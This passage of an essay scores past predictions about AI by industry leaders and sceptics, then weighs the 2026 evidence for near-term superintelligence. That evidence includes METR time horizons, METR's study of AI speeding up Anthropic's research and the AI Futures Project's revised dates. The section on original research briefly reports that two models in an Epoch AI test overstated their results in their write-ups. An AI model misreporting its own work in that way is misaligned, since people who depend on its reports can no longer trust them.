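| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020; a small service with human supervisors began in 2025 | False |
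| Musk, spring 2024 | AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 | No such system | False |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 and change what companies produce | Plain at some software companies by 2026, hard to see elsewhere | Late |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | About half in mid-2026; more than 80% at Anthropic | False; late at Anthropic |
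| Schmidt, April 2025 | AI replaces the vast majority of programmers within a year | Most still had jobs | False |
| Hassabis, spring 2025 | AGI in about five to ten years | Not due until 2030 to 2035 | Open |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can have novel insights, probably in 2026 | AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 | True |
| Schmidt, July 2025 | Rapid progress by AI on unsolved mathematics | Hundreds of open problems solved by October 2026 | True |

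Schmidt made the two forecasts three months apart, with the same view of the technology. The one about programmers failed because employers have to decide to replace them, and employers have customers, contracts and old software to consider. The one about mathematics held up because a proof only has to be correct, and Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw what happened in that field.

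Musk is notorious for missing his dates, but his forecasts for self-driving cars have slipped much faster than his forecasts for AI. At the end of 2015 he expected full self-driving in about two years, and in 2019 he said that a million robotaxis would be on the road the next year "for sure". The predicted wait hardly shrank as the years passed. In July 2020 he expected AI vastly smarter than people in less than five years, or by mid-2025. In 2024 he gave the end of 2025, and in January 2026 the end of 2026 or, at the latest, 2027. His date for AI therefore moved by about two years in five and a half. Some of this apparent steadiness comes from the wording, because the target became easier over the same period, from AI vastly smarter than humans to AI smarter than any one of them. Still, Musk's AI forecasts don't show the repeated fixed wait that would suggest bias.

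Successful predictions get much less attention. Neither list of predictions includes one that Amodei made at the same event in March 2025, when he said that Anthropic's models might reach its third safety level that year. At that level, a model could give an unskilled person help with chemical or biological weapons that would otherwise require a doctorate in virology. In May 2025 Anthropic put the matching protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that level.

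Todd concluded that when leaders said "six months" they usually meant six to 18, or one to three times the stated wait. Altman's forecast of novel insights came true within the stated time. Tripling Amodei's outer limit of six months extends it to September 2026, by which time Anthropic may well have reached 90 percent. The industry as a whole almost certainly had not, since its average was near half in the spring. Musk's robotaxi forecast failed even with the extra time. It looked about 20 months ahead, so tripling the wait extended it to the spring of 2024, when Tesla had no robotaxis.

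The other failed forecasts can't contradict Todd's rule yet, because it triples every deadline. Under the rule, Schmidt's forecast about programmers has until April 2028, and Musk's about AI has until the middle of 2029. The rule is also vaguer for longer forecasts. Applied to Hassabis's, it gives anything from five to thirty years. Simon's 1957 chess prediction would have broken the rule, since it took forty years to come true instead of ten. The rule is a decent summary of what leaders said in the past two years about software and mathematics, which is what Todd set out to score, but there is no good reason to extend it to superintelligence.

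Amodei would accept some correction of this kind. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that progress had gone about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of a year or two is modest for a five-year forecast, but it is two to four times the length of a six-month forecast.

Several of Amodei's claims are still open. At Davos in January 2026, he said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most software engineering (Fortune, 2026), so the latest date for that claim is January 2027. In the 2025 talk, he expected models as intelligent as Nobel laureates in many fields, and able to do any remote job, in "two years, three years, maybe four years", and he was 70 or 80 percent confident of this. This is the closest he came to giving a date for something like superintelligence, and the prediction can be scored because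 it has a probability and a final year, 2029. Anthropic has also said that it expects powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research worries that the company will be slow to admit it if this prediction fails.

The company's newest forecasts are easier to check. In June 2026 it wrote that, if the trend held, AI could handle tasks in 2026 that take a skilled person days, and tasks in 2027 that take weeks. The 2026 forecast was a safe one, since the same report cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, or two working days. The 2027 forecast is a more meaningful test.

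### The sceptics' dates

Hubert Dreyfus was right about the programs of 1965 but wrong about computers, and today's sceptics have a similarly mixed record. They include Gary Marcus, who has criticised neural networks for decades; Yann LeCun, who helped invent them and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025; and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

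| Who and when | What they expected | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, January 2018 | Popular press stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning is over | GPT-3 came out in 2020, and the boom followed | Wrong in substance |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028 | The market leader aimed for ten by the end of 2026 | Right, almost certainly |
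| Brooks, January 2018 | No driverless taxi with free choice of stops in any major US city before 2032 | Waymo already offers this | Wrong on an ordinary reading |
| LeCun, January 2022 | Language models will not learn simple physical facts from text | They answered his example within a year | False |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Faster progress | False |
| LeCun, January 2025 | Within five years nobody sensible will build AI around language models | Due by January 2030 | Open |
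| Krishna, March 2025 | AI writes 20 to 30% of code, not 90% | 51.9% in mid-2026 | Too low |
| Marcus, on Schmidt's July 2025 forecast | "Pure fantasy" | The forecast came true by autumn 2026 | False |

LeCun's example was an object lying on a table. Everyone knows that if you push the table, the object moves with it, but LeCun thought no text explains this. He said that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn it. ChatGPT came out that November and could answer such questions easily. His more general point, that reading about the physical world isn't enough to act in it, has held up better, since robots still can't reliably fold laundry.

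Marcus's 2022 article in the magazine *Nautilus*, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, gave no date or measure of progress, but the claim in its title was about the present, and it was wrong. His opening example held up better. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and said that hospitals should stop training new ones, but hospitals still needed radiologists in 2022 and still do.

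Marcus also made a narrower claim in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after about half a trillion dollars of investment. That was true, but no other approach had produced AGI either. Since then, most of the progress has come from a mixture of methods. Todd lists larger training runs, reinforcement learning, letting models work longer on each answer, and software that lets them act as agents. Only the first is the kind of scaling Marcus criticised, so he may turn out to be right that making language models bigger would not have been enough. He had also long recommended joining neural networks to symbolic tools, which modern systems do whenever they run a program or a proof checker. Neither point supports his forecasts of slower progress. In an interview with Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*, he thought language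 models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". But Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites an assessment by METR that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025.

Marcus's dismissal of Schmidt was his worst mistake, because the subject was narrow and he was soon proved wrong. By November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had used in 2012 as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict.

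Brooks deserves more credit for his method than either of them does. On January 1, 2018, he published a table of dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to grade it every year until 2050. In Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concludes that his predictions have held up well but were, overall, "a little too optimistic". That fairly describes his record on machines that move. In 2018, when car-makers were promising driverless vehicles within about three years, he expected them to spread slowly from city to city, and they did. His prediction that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US sales before 2027 annoyed some readers, but their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent. He also expected no robot before 2028 that could help old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and no current robot can reliably do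 even one of them.

Brooks's record on AI software is weaker than his scorecard suggests. He predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He takes credit for the arrival of large language models, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. But large language models are a form of deep learning, so their success counts against his prediction that something else would take over.

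Predictions about driverless taxis are harder to grade. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but Brooks objects that people in control centres can send them instructions. A good example is the San Francisco power failure of December 20, 2025, when Waymo's cars met about 7,000 dark traffic signals and requested human confirmation at some of them. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, Brooks agrees to count such services as driverless when he grades the prediction about 50 cities, since it comes true for him either way. But he still treats his prediction that no service with free choice of stops would exist before 2032 as open. If Waymo counts as driverless for the first prediction, it should also count for the second, which would mean the second has already failed.

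Most of Brooks's predictions also take the form "no earlier than". Such a forecast fails only if the thing comes early, so it is safe for anything difficult. Brooks counts "not before 2028" as correct even if the robot never arrives. Company leaders' forecasts have the opposite weakness, because leaders predict that something will happen by a certain date and are counted wrong if it happens later. Someone who said "not before 2028" about everything in 2018 would have looked right about robots but wrong about mathematics.

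Sceptics have also been right that AI would be slow to change the economy. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global, who wrote in October that companies outside the technology industry had made no money from AI and that there was no sign of faster productivity growth. Most of the forecasters Todd scored also expected slow economic change, so the sceptics were not unusual in predicting it.

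Williams distinguishes sceptics who deny what AI systems can do from those who doubt how fast the consequences will follow. Sceptics of the first kind made nearly all the failed claims in the table. Williams sympathises with the second kind, but says that even their best arguments are about speed and scale, not direction.

### Motives, and evidence of bias

Company leaders have obvious reasons to say that superintelligence is near, since it helps them raise money, hire people and get attention from governments. Marcus (2024), in *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite*, accuses them of manipulating the public. But a motive to exaggerate isn't evidence that they did. Showing bias requires errors that mostly favour the speaker's interests, or false statements about things the speaker could have checked.

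Todd found company leaders a little too optimistic, which is some evidence of bias. But independent forecasters, who had nothing to sell, were further off in the other direction. If money had badly distorted the leaders' forecasts, it should have been easy to make better ones over the past two years, and it wasn't. The leaders could also see unreleased models, which would make their forecasts both earlier and more accurate.

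Misstatements about the present are stronger evidence than failed predictions, because nobody can blame them on an unpredictable future. Amodei's "absolutely true" is one example. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's programming agent, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company, according to Fortune. Four months later the official figure was more than 80 percent. Both men's errors favoured Anthropic. The company is much more careful in its published report, where it calls its estimate that engineers produce eight times as much code as in 2024 "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Redwood Research sensibly concludes that readers should trust precise written figures from the company and discount what its leaders say on stage. Redwood is not a hostile judge, since its own median date for AI that fully automates research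 engineering at the leading company is around the start of 2032.

Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates. These people share an employer and its interests, so incentives can't fully explain their disagreement.

Leaders' spending is another check on their claims. Patel asked Amodei why, if such powerful AI was so close, Anthropic didn't buy far more computing power. He answered that a company that bought enough for the fast case could go bankrupt if it was wrong by even a year about its revenue. His answer is reasonable and fits a stated confidence of 70 or 80 percent. But outsiders shouldn't rely entirely on his dates, since his own company doesn't.

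Forecasts and warnings can also hurt the leaders who make them. Amodei said in 2025 that if progress stopped, people might "spend the next ten years laughing at me". He also said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure that the model was safe, and so missed the chance to do what ChatGPT did. He thinks this had real commercial consequences. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than any speech, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because it came just before ChatGPT, when nobody knew how large the commercial opportunity would be, and so the company expected to lose less than it did. The delay shows that Anthropic took the risks seriously, which has little to do with whether its dates are right.

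Self-selection is harder to see than fundraising and probably matters more. People who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it, and those whose optimism proved right now run companies. Amodei says Anthropic's founders were among the first, around 2019, to believe that larger models trained on more data would keep improving. They deserve credit for being right, but someone equally sure of a different method would not be running a leading AI company or giving interviews about it today. The good record of today's leaders is therefore partly a result of selection.

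In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews offers the best case for trusting believers anyway. As a journalist in 2015, he went to a conference full of people worried about AI and wrote that they were making a mistake. He now says that he was plainly wrong. Several of those people staked their careers on the idea, including one who helped to found Anthropic and another who is responsible for Claude's personality. Matthews also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, some of whose speculation went badly wrong. Nobody writes articles about conceding to them. Believers' confidence alone is weak evidence, since they would have joined the field only if they had it, though this selection doesn't show that they are mistaken.

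Leaders can help make their own forecasts come true. An executive who predicts the share of code that AI will write can also order employees to use AI, and DX lists company mandates among the reasons that share has risen. Redwood Research notes that a company's staff may use AI as much as possible simply to learn how, which raises the share without saving much work. Forecasts can also attract investment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews reports that it is heading for $650 billion to $700 billion. Some of that money came from investors who believed such projections. Belief has much less influence over whether a proof is correct, so successful forecasts about mathematics are better evidence of foresight than those about revenue, investment or use.

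Matthews was sceptical in 2015 largely because he assumed that banks, insurers and most computer scientists would say something if AI were about to matter. He later decided that they had little incentive to forecast at all. He also admits to a bias against anything that sounded like futurism, which he thinks academics share. Academics risk more embarrassment by endorsing a wild prediction that fails than by ignoring one that comes true, because most of their colleagues will have ignored it too. That would push respectable opinion towards late dates, and the surveys and tournaments did underestimate AI. But fear of embarrassment may not have been the cause, because honest forecasters who extended the slower trend of earlier years would have made the same mistake.

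Individual sceptics can also profit from doubt. Marcus sells books about it. LeCun left Meta to start a company that is developing an alternative to language models, so he now raises money on the claim that they are a dead end. Brooks runs a robotics company and compares its machines favourably with Waymo's in the post that grades his predictions. These are motives, as fundraising is, but Brooks's two standards for a driverless taxi are closer to evidence of bias. They resemble Amodei's two standards for 90 percent of the code, because each man judged his own forecast and picked the reading that favoured him.

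Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independence is plainly right for grading forecasts, but it is a disadvantage in making them, because outsiders see the newest systems months after their developers do. Redwood Research suggests that companies publish more forecasts for the next three to twelve months, on questions that outsiders can settle, such as which software tasks AI will do unaided. It also worries that harsh grading will persuade executives to stop making forecasts.

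## The case for early dates in 2026, and the objections

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky argued from a handful of working programs, and nobody could measure how fast those programs were improving. People who expect superintelligence soon now have better evidence. The evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, and in 2026 it also studied how much AI speeds up the building of AI. AI has also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. Those proofs are beyond dispute, but they don't indicate when superintelligence will arrive. People can calculate dates from METR's rates of progress, but most of the disagreement is about what those rates measure.

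### How long a task AI can complete

METR gives models software tasks that skilled people have also done, and estimates how long people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. This is the model's task time horizon. It measures difficulty, not working time; a model may need only minutes for a task that takes people an hour. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

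The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for errors in the human times, some of which come from only a few attempts or from estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be anything from about 12 to 62 hours.

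Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes early progress less impressive but recent progress more so, because all the growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes.

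The trend may still slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR revised its tasks in early 2026, predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. A company can multiply its spending on a method quickly only while that spending is small. This is a good argument, but no slowdown had appeared by November.

Even people who work with these measurements find them hard to predict. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours was only slightly above her January forecast, though the harder tasks make the two difficult to compare.

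### How much AI speeds up its own development

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines that help design better machines. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was helping to develop better AI at Anthropic. The team studied internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate.

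METR measured capability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

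These estimates are uncertain. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. It may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the later rise isn't real, or because its competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing the current acceleration mainly to AI, so outsiders largely have to trust that judgement. METR took no payment for the study. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the finding probably doesn't just reflect the team's expectations.

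To double the pace of progress, AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve through larger training runs and better algorithms. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, then

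speed of algorithmic progress = √(speed of researchers' work × experimental compute)

If compute for experiments stays on its old trend, researchers must work four to nine times as fast to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also find the easiest improvements first, so Cotra estimates that the speedup needed by now is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a 12-fold speedup. Cotra argues that if the acceleration causes further acceleration, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

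METR is more cautious about the models it has tested. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, although the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, publishes its changes of mind along with its reasons. It uses three milestones:

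- **Automated Coder:** a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than the top human experts at virtually every task. Superintelligence requires a larger margin.

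| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians later | Trends, war games and expert feedback |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) | Less help expected from AI before it fully automates coding |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | New time-horizon data and models |
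| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 (all the forecasters) | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 when the scenario came out, so the common description of these changes as a move from 2027 to 2030 and back exaggerates them. The first revision was still substantial. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point.

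Progress in 2025 had also disappointed some people who expected a sudden jump. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen fairly good arguments for a horizon of eight hours by that August. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than the historical 210 days but slower than those arguments had suggested.

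The date began to move earlier in spring 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited METR's revised measurements and results from newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. By August the group was less comfortable relying on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It therefore began to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work *u* times as fast with AI as without it, the group tracks how quickly *u* − 1 doubles.

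METR's assessment then caused the largest change. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. The forecasters now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

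Lifland and colleagues support the new dates with several methods, most of which give a date in 2027 or the first half of 2028. But the methods share much of their evidence, including Anthropic's staff surveys and METR's estimate, so their agreement provides less support than it appears to. One method keeps only the runs of the old model that match METR's estimate, and these give a median of February 2027. Such runs were very unlikely under the old model, and the group hasn't firmly established why that model was wrong. It was reasonable to move the date earlier, but the new date depends heavily on one estimate that outsiders can't fully check.

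Mathematics was a major reason for another change of mind that month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His change is notable because surveyed researchers had been most wrong about mathematics. But a new way of training models, unlike a proof, needs experiments that may be slow and expensive.

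### Whether AI can do original research

One objection is that AI still can't do the original part of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, which makes their results much less informative.

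*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness. AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. METR found that models also struggle with tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

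The optimists' best reply comes from *TasteVal* (2026), in which Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI chooses experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 experts designed experiments for eight open-ended research tasks, and the same coding agent ran them all. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute. AI models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

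The two results are compatible. *TasteVal* gave the model a question to investigate efficiently, while Epoch AI required a new idea and judged it against a successful human method. That is a demanding standard, because most human attempts to invent a method fail too. Together the results suggest that AI can already take over much of the work of testing ideas, but they don't show that it can replace the people who have the best ones. Epoch AI's result covers only two models and one method, so it would be unwise to assume that the gap will last.

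Another objection is that AI does much worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from capability scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

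The estimated horizon depends heavily on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, it is shorter than on METR's by a factor of only two or three. Naam's much larger ratios may partly reflect errors in the extrapolated horizons. Still, the companies' data are closer to the work AI would have to take over, and anyone who extrapolates from METR's tasks to a whole research department needs to explain why the companies' figures are so much lower.

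### Experiments and computing power

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later became doubtful. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR ruled out training compute as a large part of the explanation, but not experimental compute. According to a model by Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even without any extra help from AI. The doubled rate is only an illustration, but Tadepalli thinks it extremely likely that experimental compute has grown faster than usual, because a company should give its researchers more computing power when they become more productive.

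This argument partly supports the optimists. If Anthropic bought more experimental compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still indirectly caused the acceleration. But chips cost money and take time to obtain, so an acceleration that depends on them can't compound as quickly as one that needs only software. The optimists reply that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and that AI that chooses experiments well needs less compute per result. The *TasteVal* result supports the second reply, but Anthropic redacted METR's bottleneck analysis.

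Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes researchers anything like ten times as fast. Even a sevenfold speedup would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best AI. This assumes that a team's speed rises with the square root of its size, so that working seven times as fast is worth having 49 times as many people. Losing the AI would then slow the company as much as losing 48 of every 49 researchers.

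OpenAI has asked its researchers a similar question. Tadepalli estimates from their answers that the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, this implies a speedup of 1/√0.6, or about 1.3. That is the gain over a model from late 2025, not over having no AI. But for the total speedup to be sevenfold, GPT-5.2 would have to have made researchers about five times as fast, which is hard to believe. The survey is good evidence that the speedups informally reported by Anthropic's staff are too high.

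Tadepalli's explanations don't fully account for METR's estimate either. Smaller speedups like those in the survey would make overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. Even if experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate and contributed the full 1.24, the combined figure would be less than 1.4, well short of METR's 1.9. That figure does match the lower estimate METR got by including other developers' models.

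Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind's newest models have caught up in public tests, although he thinks its internal models were weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If better internal AI already gave a decisive advantage, those two companies should have pulled further ahead. This is suggestive, but he admits that there is probably still a gap between the companies' internal models.

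### From AI research to superintelligence

Tadepalli's most important objection is that a Superhuman AI Researcher might still be far from superintelligence. The objection would apply even if METR were right about everything, because METR studied progress towards automating AI research. Such a researcher could be excellent at improving models for programming and mathematics but lack the data to match the best surgeons, negotiators or biologists. Collecting those data may take years, because it can depend on human work, patients' recoveries or laboratory experiments. The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from one milestone to the next as more AI research, so evidence of faster research automatically brings its date for superintelligence closer.

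Optimists can answer that a superhuman researcher would work on this problem too, and might find ways to learn from much less data. People learn new jobs without millions of examples, so such methods are possible in principle. But nobody has measured how quickly AI would find them. METR's assessment is therefore a good reason to expect faster progress in AI research, but a much weaker reason to expect superintelligence by a particular year.

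Ege Erdil, who doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI, still expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published in November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation, but also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project's members give 35 to 65 percent for a similar level of AI before 2028. They and Erdil disagree, but by less than a comparison of 2027 with 2040 suggests.

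### What to watch until the end of 2028

The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is the earliest and clearest test. It will have failed if AI companies still need human researchers at the start of 2028. However, the forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so a missed date would be much weaker evidence against it if companies had agreed to limits like those OpenAI proposed in November. The group's forecast of Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a weaker test, because a probability near 50 percent scores about the same whether or not the event happens.

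Time horizons should also help show which side is right. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 2,700 hours, more than a working year, by November 2028. If it doubles every seven months, the older rate, it would be about 290 hours, or seven working weeks. METR may struggle to measure the longer horizon, since it would need people to spend a year on a single task. Naam's comparison could be more useful by then, because companies can keep recording how AI performs on their ordinary work.

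A second METR study of Anthropic could test whether the acceleration is self-reinforcing. The AI Futures Project expects the speedup to keep growing, whereas a one-time gain from extra experiments would level off or fade. Anthropic would also have to disclose how fast its experimental compute has grown, so that AI's contribution can be separated from that of chips. Sarma and colleagues suggest a simpler threshold: forecasters with late dates should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. In September, Anthropic said Claude leads about a quarter of its research, so the company could report passing half within two years. An outside evaluator should check the figure, because companies and their staff have overstated such numbers before.

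Epoch AI could repeat its test each year with a human method invented after the models finished training. If models regularly matched such methods, the best current evidence that AI lacks original research ideas would no longer hold. If they still did poorly at work without quick, reliable feedback, Tadepalli's main objection would look right. If they improved at that work too, a date as late as 2040 would be much harder to defend.

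## How much weight a researcher's confidence deserves

In 1960 Herbert Simon gave machines twenty years to become capable of any work a man can do. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Many people who remember the first forecast see no reason to believe the second. Their argument runs like this:

1. Since the 1950s, AI researchers have repeatedly said that machines would soon match or surpass people.
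2. The dates passed and no such machine existed.
3. Researchers who say "soon" today are like the earlier ones in the ways that matter.
4. So their confidence deserves little weight.

Step 2 has to be true, because if something hasn't happened yet, every past date predicted for it was wrong. The argument depends mostly on step 3. People who accept step 4 also tend to add a fifth step, that superintelligence must be far off, but this doesn't follow from the other four.

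### Whether today's forecasters resemble the founders

The founders who predicted early dates did not represent the whole field. In Donald Michie's 1972 survey, only about a quarter of computer scientists expected adult human-level machines within 20 years. Today's most confident forecasters are also a minority. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, most experts in a Forecasting Research Institute study doubted that AI would advance fast enough to reach superintelligence by the end of the decade. It is therefore fair to compare the confident minorities of 1960 and 2026, but not to say that AI researchers in general have been promising this for 70 years. Nor is it fair to count Simon's misses against another forecaster unless the two reason alike. Simon had no scored forecasting record when he made his predictions, whereas two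 members of the AI Futures Project finished in the top 16 of 413 in a scored contest.

Most of the founders' missed dates were for human-level AI. Superintelligence is harder, so those misses should count at least as heavily against anyone who gives a date for it. But the remaining distance is shorter than it was in 1960, because machines have since done much of what the founders couldn't get them to do, including beating the world chess champion and handling ordinary language.

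The evidence has changed most since Simon's time. Today's forecasters can extend measured trends, which Simon didn't have, and this method did best in Mullins's study of old forecasts. But no measured trend covers the last step, from an excellent AI researcher to superintelligence, so step 3 of the argument is roughly right about superintelligence and mostly wrong about the milestones before it.

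The argument from past failure is an outside view, because it relies on how forecasts similar to today's turned out. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that this approach improves accuracy in some fields, but they note that people seldom justify their choice of similar cases. They suggest testing such arguments by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. They try this on the economist Robin Hanson's model, which treats farming and industry as steps in a series of revolutions and predicts that another one, probably involving AI, is due. If Europe had had less coal, industry might have come later, and the model would give a different date for AI.

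Researchers' failed forecasts are also very little evidence of how near superintelligence is, though they are evidence about the people who made them. If Simon had kept his forecasts to himself and Claude Shannon's doubts had become famous instead, the field would now have a reputation for caution, but superintelligence would be just as near or far away as it is.

### What a false alarm changes

A smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast is a bad alarm, but it doesn't make the kitchen any less flammable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, makes the same point more exactly. It works with odds, so that a 20 percent chance is odds of 20 to 80:

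odds after hearing "soon" = odds before × (chance they say "soon" if it is true ÷ chance they say "soon" if it is false)

False alarms raise the probability that researchers say "soon" when superintelligence is not near, which lowers the likelihood ratio towards one. At a ratio of one, their prediction leaves the odds unchanged. The ratio could fall below one only if researchers were less likely to say "soon" when it was true than when it was false, and nobody has suggested that. So a record of false alarms should at most return us to what we would have believed if the researchers had said nothing.

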